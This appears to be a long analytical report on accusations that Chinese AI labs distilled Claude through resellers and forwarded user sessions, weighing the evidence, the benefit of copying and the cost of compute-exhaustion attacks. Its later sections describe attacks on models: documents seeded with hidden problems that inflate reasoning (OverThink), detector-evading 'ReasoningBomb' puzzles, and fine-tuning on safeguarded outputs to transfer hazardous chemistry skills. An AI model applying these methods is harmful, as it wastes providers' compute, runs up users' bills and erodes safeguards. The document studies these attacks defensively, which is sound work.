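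### How the operators got access

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers therefore needs someone else's account, which resellers supply. The usual intermediary is a transfer station, which forwards the laboratory's requests to the provider through its own accounts and sends back the answers. The provider sees the station's account and payment details, and the station can keep a copy of every request and answer.

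According to Anthropic, these resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities with fake or stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from companies and individuals. Anthropic reported in February that resellers most often abused accounts for education, security research and start-up companies. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

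Banning accounts one at a time has little effect on such a network, because a new account soon replaces each one. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI list other routes besides transfer stations: direct API accounts, cloud companies that host the models, and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one interface and strip out details about the user. Chinese companies also share premium subscriptions among their developers to save money. The agencies believe that the companies split their traffic among these routes so that no single provider sees all of it.

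Using a reseller is not proof of copying, as SCSP points out. Many customers want a model they can't buy where they live, and some want it for other kinds of fraud. Anthropic's September report includes a network of dating apps on which three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Its operators sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, more than in Xiaomi's whole campaign, and none were for copying a model. They also got most of their access through resellers based in China.

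### The trade in saved conversations

Anthropic says that some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude, without the customers' knowledge, and offer them to laboratories as training data. It says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed this data and to launch and monitor training runs.

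A laboratory that buys transcripts can copy a model without sending the provider any requests, and the people who did send them were ordinary users with ordinary purposes. Account limits and searches for suspicious traffic therefore can't catch the buyer, though they may catch the reseller. The exchange counts may also miss a large part of the data sold, and Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime.

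In the September report, Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this selection that MiniMax built the service to collect customers' conversations. A company that only wanted to make money from resale would also have reason to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, since customers can't easily buy them in China, but it would have less reason to leave out its own. Anthropic doesn't name the shell company or say how many conversations the service saved.

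### Companies that passed on their own users' requests

Some of the accused could use their own customers' requests instead of inventing or buying prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude without telling them and showed them Claude's answers in place of Kimi's. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

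According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with selected customers. They were using DeepSeek's models through programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also work with other companies' models. Anthropic doesn't say why DeepSeek chose them, but their sessions would contain the long records of tool use that are hard to obtain elsewhere.

Anthropic says Xiaomi did not show Claude's answers to the users whose coding sessions it replayed. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi's free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, which Xiaomi later extended, was meant partly to collect these sessions, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but free trials are common and Anthropic has published no evidence of what Xiaomi intended.

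Real users' requests have advantages for a laboratory over invented ones. They cover the tasks people actually bring, include the mistakes and half-finished files of real projects, and are hard to tell from normal traffic because real people wrote them. But the users lose privacy. Someone who chose a Chinese service had their words sent to an American company under a third party's account, possibly through a reseller that kept its own copy.

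The forwarded and replayed sessions contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although in Xiaomi's case Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was exposed. Anthropic thinks the practices probably break privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service. It says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

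Some of the material was far more sensitive. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic believes to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese firms. DeepSeek forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database in requests from someone handling data for an agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. It also forwarded the work of engineers building a police system to check people's movements against records by national identity number.

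The people in those records were not customers of anyone involved and had no say at any stage. As the examples show, the exposure extended to Anthropic's investigators, who could read the conversations closely enough to describe them.

### Requests per account

The average number of exchanges per account gives a rough idea of how heavily each account was used. The February campaigns had 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account over an unknown period. On Alibaba's busiest day, somewhat more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, an average of about 860 each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

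| Campaign | Exchanges per account | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February post | 670 | Not given | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 1,150 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 860 | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 56 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, June | 11,000 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 270 | 20 | 13 |
| OpenAI's July case, peak | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*Calculated from the figures of Anthropic and OpenAI.*

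The figure for Zhipu is correct only if all of the roughly 3 million exchanges in those ten days went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic mentions. If those accounts carried only the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in one data-cleaning process, the average falls to about 280 per account per day. All the figures are averages, and a few accounts may have carried most of the traffic.

Even so, a limit on each account does little to stop a campaign, because the operator can spread requests across more accounts. Sending N requests a day under a daily limit of L takes N/L accounts. To send 3 million a day under a limit of 500, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts, fewer than a third of the number the largest known reseller network ran at once. A limit of 100 would raise that to 30,000, but it would also stop many paying customers. A developer whose programming agent takes several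 hundred steps in a session can pass 860 requests in a day of ordinary use.

No workable limit on requests per account would stop the slower campaigns. Xiaomi's accounts averaged 13 requests a day each and Moonshot's averaged 6, fewer than many people send to a chatbot. In the July case, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days, an average of two a day each. OpenAI counted only prompts that matched the pattern it was looking for, so the same users may have sent others.

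At these rates, the size of a campaign depends on the number of available accounts rather than the allowance on each. If the network of 20,000 accounts had run at Alibaba's peak rate, it could have sent about 17 million requests in one day, more than the total from the three campaigns described in the February post.

### How the accusers identified the companies

To link millions of requests to a company, the provider has to show first that thousands of accounts with different names belong together, and then that a particular company controls them.

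To find accounts that were working together, Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, apparently to spread the load. To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses, technical details of the requests and the servers involved, and in some cases asked other companies that had seen the same activity. It says these details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each identification.

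The forwarded requests also help identify the sender, because anyone sending questions that people had addressed to Kimi must have had access to Kimi's customers. An intermediary between Moonshot and those customers could have forwarded the questions, but it would normally have little reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one. The content of requests can also reveal intent. Anthropic says that Zhipu employees tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

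Outsiders can check very little of this. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains and network addresses that other investigators can look up, but it published nothing similar for the copying campaigns. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot, as Johnson notes, and declined to give more detail "for security reasons". In August, outside researchers reported to OpenAI a weakness similar to the one the July operators had used. Their finding supports the claim that hidden reasoning could leak, but it does not show who collected it.

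OpenAI, Anthropic and the US agencies all name DeepSeek and Moonshot, which adds some weight to the accusations. But the accusers aren't independent, because the companies share information with one another and with the government. The companies also compete with those they accuse. Anthropic has a stated political interest as well. In its February post, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and its letter on Alibaba reached the senators before a hearing on AI. The claims may still be true, but these ties and interests are a reason to want the evidence.

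Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek conflicts with public release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. Neither was publicly available in the stated period, and R1 had already come out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns under one date, but the claim can't be right as written. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI offers free under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

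The agencies and Anthropic also differ over Moonshot. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is close to what Kratsios had alleged in July. Anthropic published its report two days after the advisory and did not repeat this accusation, the most prominent one about Fable. It described the campaigns it attributed as aimed at its Opus-class models, and mentioned an attempt on Fable only in connection with Zhipu. The agencies may have had other information, and not all the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus.

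The advisory's broadest claim is that copying is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that the companies wanted the answers badly, but not how much of a finished model came from those answers. Determining that would require the training records or experiments on the models.

### What the accused and their defenders answer

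Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government and from commentators. On 24 April, the day after the White House memo, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations "groundless" and a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). In July, China responded to the charge against Moonshot by insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026). In September, the Ministry of Commerce said the US accusations had no basis in fact or law (*Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, Caixin, 2026).

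Alibaba did not respond to requests from Reuters and the Global Times for comment on the June letter. The Global Times instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic had not yet accused. Tian argued that distillation is standard across the industry, that Chinese companies advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wants to deny others the means it used to advance. The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission, and quoted Elon Musk's remark that Anthropic is "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

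Distillation is a standard method, and the accusers say so too. They object to fraudulent accounts, stolen keys and broken terms of service, which Tian's argument does not cover. Anthropic's settlement with authors may weaken its moral standing, and it is fair to ask why books and model answers should be treated differently, but the settlement has no bearing on whether Alibaba sent 151 million requests.

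The objection that evidence is lacking is harder to dismiss. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers outside China had also noted the lack of proof that Moonshot had copied Fable, and that some credited Kimi K3 with its own technical innovations. In its September report, Anthropic answered part of this objection with figures and case descriptions, but did not release data that sceptics could examine.

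The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over one of the accusations, that they sent sensitive user data to Claude. The article cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. An investigation doesn't prove the accusation, but officials there can demand the companies' server records, which would show whether requests addressed to Kimi and DeepSeek were sent on to Anthropic's servers.

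## How much the copying models gain

Even if every accusation about the campaigns is accurate, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. An operator can collect many answers and gain little from training on them, and a well-known early study of copying found something close to that.

### Early copies learned the style

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's models and reported that the copies came close to the original. The developers of one copy, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They didn't have to query ChatGPT for their broad training set, because users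 had already posted enough conversations online.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, Wikipedia facts and programming, the broadly trained copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Training them on more conversations did not change this.

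The copies had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for Meta's original LLaMA model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the copy answered a technical question in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the answer was completely wrong.

Copying one narrow skill worked better. The group had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained other copies only on these.

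| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

*Score on Natural Questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.*

With the targeted data, the larger copy closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. But 6,000 short answers can't contain many of the facts needed for the test. The copy probably learned mainly to put facts it already held into the form the test accepts. The test counts only exact matches, which may also be why training on long conversational replies lowered the scores.

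Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that fine-tuning mostly draws this ability out. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding ChatGPT answers. They noted that they had tried only supervised fine-tuning on simply collected data, and that using the teacher model in reinforcement learning might do more.

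### Stronger students and fuller answers

Since 2023, student models have been built on much stronger models, and teachers' answers have begun to include long reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights, together with smaller models it had trained on R1's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA is a graduate-level science test.

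| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored less than nine points above guessing. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, the students would have needed several times more pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores. It also estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data. After training on only 1,000 examples, the s1 project's 32-billion-weight Qwen model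 outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in competition mathematics.

These results are almost two years old. Experiments from 2026 used newer teachers and varied what the student's training data included. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the same change raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%, depending on the teacher. Before this training, the student had scored under 1% on GSM8K, which suggests that its answers were not in a form the test could score. Some of the GSM8K gain may therefore come from learning the answer format, as with Natural Questions.

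Reasoning also helps a student that learns from records of tool use, though less. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's sessions with websites completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena test. A student trained on only the teacher's actions, without its reasoning, completed 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 500 characters lowered the result further, to 31.0%, apparently because the student learned to break off in mid-thought. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore makes its sessions less useful to a copier, but a student can still learn much from them.

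More of the teacher's text does not always help. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) reports that students did notably worse with longer reasoning chains.

Test scores can miss what a student model has failed to learn. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) gives examples that a mathematics or programming score may not capture, such as whether the student checks its own work and recognises when a problem needs more effort. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, are often worse at recalling knowledge. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

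### The dispute over Chinese models

Each of these experiments measures what one student model gained from one set of answers, so they don't show how much of an entire industry's progress came from copying, which is the subject of the political dispute.

The US security agencies go furthest, saying that distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy. In a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the article gives no measurements for either view.

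Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which show that the practice is widespread and often quite open. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

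Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This is the right kind of experiment, because Anthropic can train a student model on Claude's answers and measure the improvement. But it has not identified the student or published the number of exchanges or the scores, so "significant" could mean anything from a few points to most of the gap between the student and Claude.

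In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic's February accusations, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued that the effect is smaller. He accepted that distillation can bring large, quick gains in an area where a company has no training process of its own. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens.

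He still did not consider it a crucial factor. Researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's answers make a student model worse, and the copying company has to do its own research to find out which answers help. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. That judgement is now outdated, because Anthropic later counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July. However, his token estimate may be too high. A programming agent usually resends the earlier part of a session with every request, so if his figure per exchange includes that text, it counts the same tokens many times.

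Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks the accused companies distil because they are short of good data. After visiting most of China's leading laboratories, he reported that the country has no equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, the American firms that pay experts to produce training material. He therefore expected independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to need distillation much more than laboratories inside large technology groups, which can use their parent companies' data. When he wrote, Anthropic had publicly accused only those three, but it has since also accused Alibaba and Xiaomi. If those accusations are right, companies with a great deal of their own user data still had a use for Claude's answers.

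Xu also predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback, since Chinese companies could pay experts for data as American ones do. This is plausible for exercises with written solutions. Long agent sessions would be harder to replace, because people can't produce them by the thousand as a model can.

Epoch AI comes closest to putting a number on the benefit. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It concludes that distillation might cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap, with larger savings for a narrow set of skills. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound.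 It calls the evidence patchy, but a several-fold saving is large for a company that can't buy enough chips, and hard to reconcile with the view that distillation hardly matters.

### What volume and timing can show

Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot for May to July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) nevertheless ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. One might expect Alibaba's models to rank above Moonshot's if the collected answers were the main source of a company's ability.

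This comparison shows that the counts are a poor measure of benefit, but the benefit could still have been large. Alibaba may have started further behind or used the answers less well, and Moonshot may have taken more from other American companies. The ranking also leaves out models whose weights a company keeps private. A fair test would compare each company's model with the one it would have built without the answers.

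Raschka measures the lag between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he looks up its score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time, then finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
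| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models had grown to 93 days, because the lag increases daily until a better open model appears. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

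Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures from other measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, the best open model was five points behind on 1 September, compared with an average gap of eight points, or about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. All these lags are measured from models on public sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are.

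A short lag isn't enough evidence to identify its cause. Meta's Llama 3.1 was about as close to the best closed models in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026, and Meta had far more computing power than Moonshot. Moonshot is ahead of Amazon, so it has evidently made up for having fewer chips, possibly through good engineering, copied answers or both.

The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle how much copying helps either. SCSP puts the gap between the best models on the Epoch index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025, all approximate readings from a chart. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts. The gap widened during 2025, although the US agencies say that several of the companies were copying in that period. By the time of Kimi K3 it had narrowed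 again to 5 points, and this second, smaller narrowing overlaps with the large campaigns of 2026.

SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that test scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. Nor does the widening of the gap in 2025 show that distillation had no effect, since the gap might have grown faster without the copied answers.

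Dates are more useful for judging the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 reached its score on 9 June. Kimi K3 was already facing accusations in July, which leaves at most about seven weeks to collect the answers, filter them and train on them. That is enough time to fine-tune on a few billion tokens, but hardly enough to build a large model from scratch. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right about Fable, its answers could have shaped the last stage of K3's training, but K3's underlying abilities must have come from earlier work, which may itself have used answers from older models.

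### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Xu argues that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, and suggests half-seriously that the United States might keep China behind by letting some distillation continue. The loss used in supervised fine-tuning gives the first claim some support. It is lowest when the student assigns every token the same probability as the teacher does, so it doesn't reward answers better than the teacher's. In Epoch AI's table, every student also scores below R1 on every test.

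However, operators rarely stop at plain imitation. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of four, an operator can train the student on only the correct attempts. The student may then solve such problems more often than the teacher did. An operator can also combine the best answers of several teachers. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, where a Claude Sonnet model was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this lead to how well Anthropic distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus.

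Reinforcement learning allows larger improvements because it rewards attempts that succeed, whether or not they resemble the teacher's. It also needs a lot of computing power, mostly to generate the student's own attempts, which a copier can't get from another model. DeepSeek showed how far a company can get this way by training an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it examples of reasoning. That model was less polished than R1, which did start from such examples.

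Reinforcement learning still depends partly on the teacher, though. A student that never solves a problem earns no reward, so it learns nothing, but a few good examples from the teacher can help it start solving some. The teacher can also write the tasks and grade the attempts, as Anthropic says Claude did for Zhipu and DeepSeek. The importance of reinforcement learning therefore counts against the agencies' claim that copying is the core of these companies' work, but the teacher can contribute more than example answers.

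A company that relies on copying will usually still lag behind its rivals, because it can't start collecting outputs until the teacher model is available, and by then its rivals may be using a stronger model internally. Epoch AI mentions this as a limit on catching up through distillation, since the leading laboratories could reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers.

### Dangerous abilities and missing safeguards

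A student may also gain abilities that its operator never asked the teacher about. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. It says this happens because the student acquires general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind this claim either.

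There is some public evidence that copying can transfer harmful capabilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), by Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers, found that training an open model on harmless-looking answers from safeguarded models could close about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted leading model in hazardous chemistry. The effect grew with the safeguarded model's ability and the amount of training data. But the group chose its requests to transfer this capability, and studied only one field. The result shows that such a transfer is possible, but it doesn't show that the transfer happens as a side effect when a company collects programming sessions.

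Anthropic also says that its safeguards do not transfer to the student. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Both can be true, because a student can learn refusals if the training set contains them, but an operator who wants useful answers has good reason to filter them out. Leading providers also run separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and a student can't copy those programs by training on the answers that get through. The 2023 test measured polite refusal of offensive prompts, which is weak protection against someone seeking help with a weapon.

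If the student's developer then publishes the weights, even inherited refusals may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones, and that people can then use the models without oversight. This is true of any capable open model, whether or not its developer copied anyone. Copying adds to the danger to the extent that it makes such models available sooner or more capable, which depends on the disputed share of their ability that comes from copying.

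## Using up computing capacity and running up bills

Requests use up computing capacity and money even when the sender throws the answers away, whereas a copying campaign succeeds only if someone keeps the answers and trains on them.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* treats slow service, high bills and model copying as possible results of the same weakness, which is that an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In the August 2026 edition the risk rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti, a security company, says the new version concentrates on reasoning models and on the gap between the cost of sending a request and the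 cost of answering it. The ranking depends partly on practitioners' votes, so the rise doesn't prove that attacks have become more common.

The harm takes four main forms, and different people bear the cost of each.

| Form | What the sender does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Sends very many requests | The provider, and other customers who have to wait |
| Expensive inputs | Makes the model write at great length | The provider under a flat plan, the customer under per-token billing |
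| Stolen access | Uses someone else's key | The key's owner |
| Free riding | Uses free trials or a company's public chatbot | The company that offers them |

### Why a busy service slows down suddenly

Suppose a machine answers one request at a time, and requests arrive at random and vary in length. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its finished answer is

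T = s/(1 − ρ),

where s is the average time the machine needs per request and ρ is its utilisation, the share of the time it is busy. At 80% utilisation, T is 5 service times. At 95% it is 20. It takes only about 19% more traffic to get from 80% to 95%, yet everyone then waits four times as long, including customers who have changed nothing.

If a machine takes an average of 0.6 seconds to process a request, it can handle 100 requests a minute. At 80 requests a minute, answers take 3 seconds on average, and at 95 they take 12. At 100, the queue keeps growing until people give up or the software starts rejecting requests.

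Large services are less fragile because many machines can share one queue. With ten machines, the same rise from 80% to 95% increases the average time from 1.2 service times to about 2.7. Batching also lets a service take more traffic before requests have to queue. A large provider therefore has more warning than the simple formula suggests, but past some point a little more traffic still causes long delays.

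Some providers have blamed outages on floods of traffic. In November 2023, OpenAI attributed intermittent ChatGPT failures to abnormal traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send traffic at once. In January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its app had just become popular around the world, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from attackers rather than new users. Such a flood can overload a company's web servers without making the model generate any tokens.

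### Few requests, very long answers

A sender can use up computing capacity with relatively few requests if each one takes a lot of computation. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *Sponge Examples*, an early study of inputs designed to waste a neural network's time and energy. They found these inputs using software that repeatedly kept the candidates that took the most effort to process and recombined them. They reported that energy use rose by a factor of 10 to 200. On Microsoft's commercial translation service, they raised the response time from about a millisecond to six seconds.

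Reasoning models give an attacker another way to use up computing capacity, because the length of the reasoning trace depends on the question, and some questions produce far more reasoning than they need. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier research in which models repeated the same reasoning when a question lacked a fact needed to answer it. An ordinary user can leave out such a fact by accident, so a very long trace isn't evidence of an attack.

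*OverThink* (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker doesn't need to send the model any requests. Many applications have a model read web pages or documents written by strangers. The researchers hid extra problems in such material, and the model worked through them before answering the user's question. They designed the problems to leave the answer unchanged, so a user would notice only a delay or a larger bill.

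| Test | Largest increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 46 times |
| FreshQA (questions about current facts) | 27 times |
| Coding agents | 12.7 times |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 12 times |

*Results from *OverThink*.*

At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost 2 cents, and 46 times as many cost 92 cents. These are the largest increases, not typical ones, and the researchers used at most 200 samples from each data set. They found common defences, such as filtering the material or having a model paraphrase it, largely ineffective. Banning the attacker's account would not help either, since the requests come from the application's genuine users.

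Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, studied attackers who send the requests themselves. They trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a very long time. To avoid running the target model to the end after each attempt, which would have slowed training as the puzzles improved, they trained a small program to predict how long the reasoning would be from an open model's internal state just after it had read the puzzle. They then tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3).

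The models generated an average of 18,759 tokens per puzzle, six to seven times as many as for normal questions. The average ratio of output to input was 287 to 1. Detectors that checked for suspicious prompts missed 99.8% of the puzzles, and a combined check of prompts and answers missed 98.4%. Earlier attacks often relied on gibberish, which a simple filter can catch, whereas these prompts read like ordinary puzzles.

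An attacker who pays by the token also pays for the long answers. At Opus 5.5's list price, 18,759 output tokens cost about 38 cents, so a thousand puzzles would cost $375. The attack makes more sense from a flat-rate or free account, which is the kind of account Liu, Wang and colleagues assume. Their attacker holds several subscriptions and stays within each one's message limit.

In the group's simulation of one server that capped answers at 32,000 tokens, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed roughly half as many normal requests. This implies that a hostile request took about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one, although hostile requests in the experiments produced only six to seven times as many tokens. The normal requests in the simulation may have been shorter than those in the experiments, and long answers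 also take more computing time per token because the cache keeps growing.

Long requests can also delay other customers more than their share of the work suggests. On a machine that handles one request at a time, the average wait before processing starts is

W = λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of requests arriving per second and E[S²] is the average of the squared processing time. Squaring gives long requests much more weight. Suppose every request takes one second and one arrives every two seconds on average. The machine is busy half the time and the average wait is 0.5 seconds. An additional 16-second request every 100 seconds raises the number of requests by only 2%, but the average wait becomes 4.5 seconds. If the same extra work came as one-second requests, the wait would be about 1 second.

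Continuous batching removes most of this effect because short requests don't have to wait for a long one to finish, unless long requests have filled the GPU memory.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that a provider uses to identify which account to charge. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using language models through stolen credentials.

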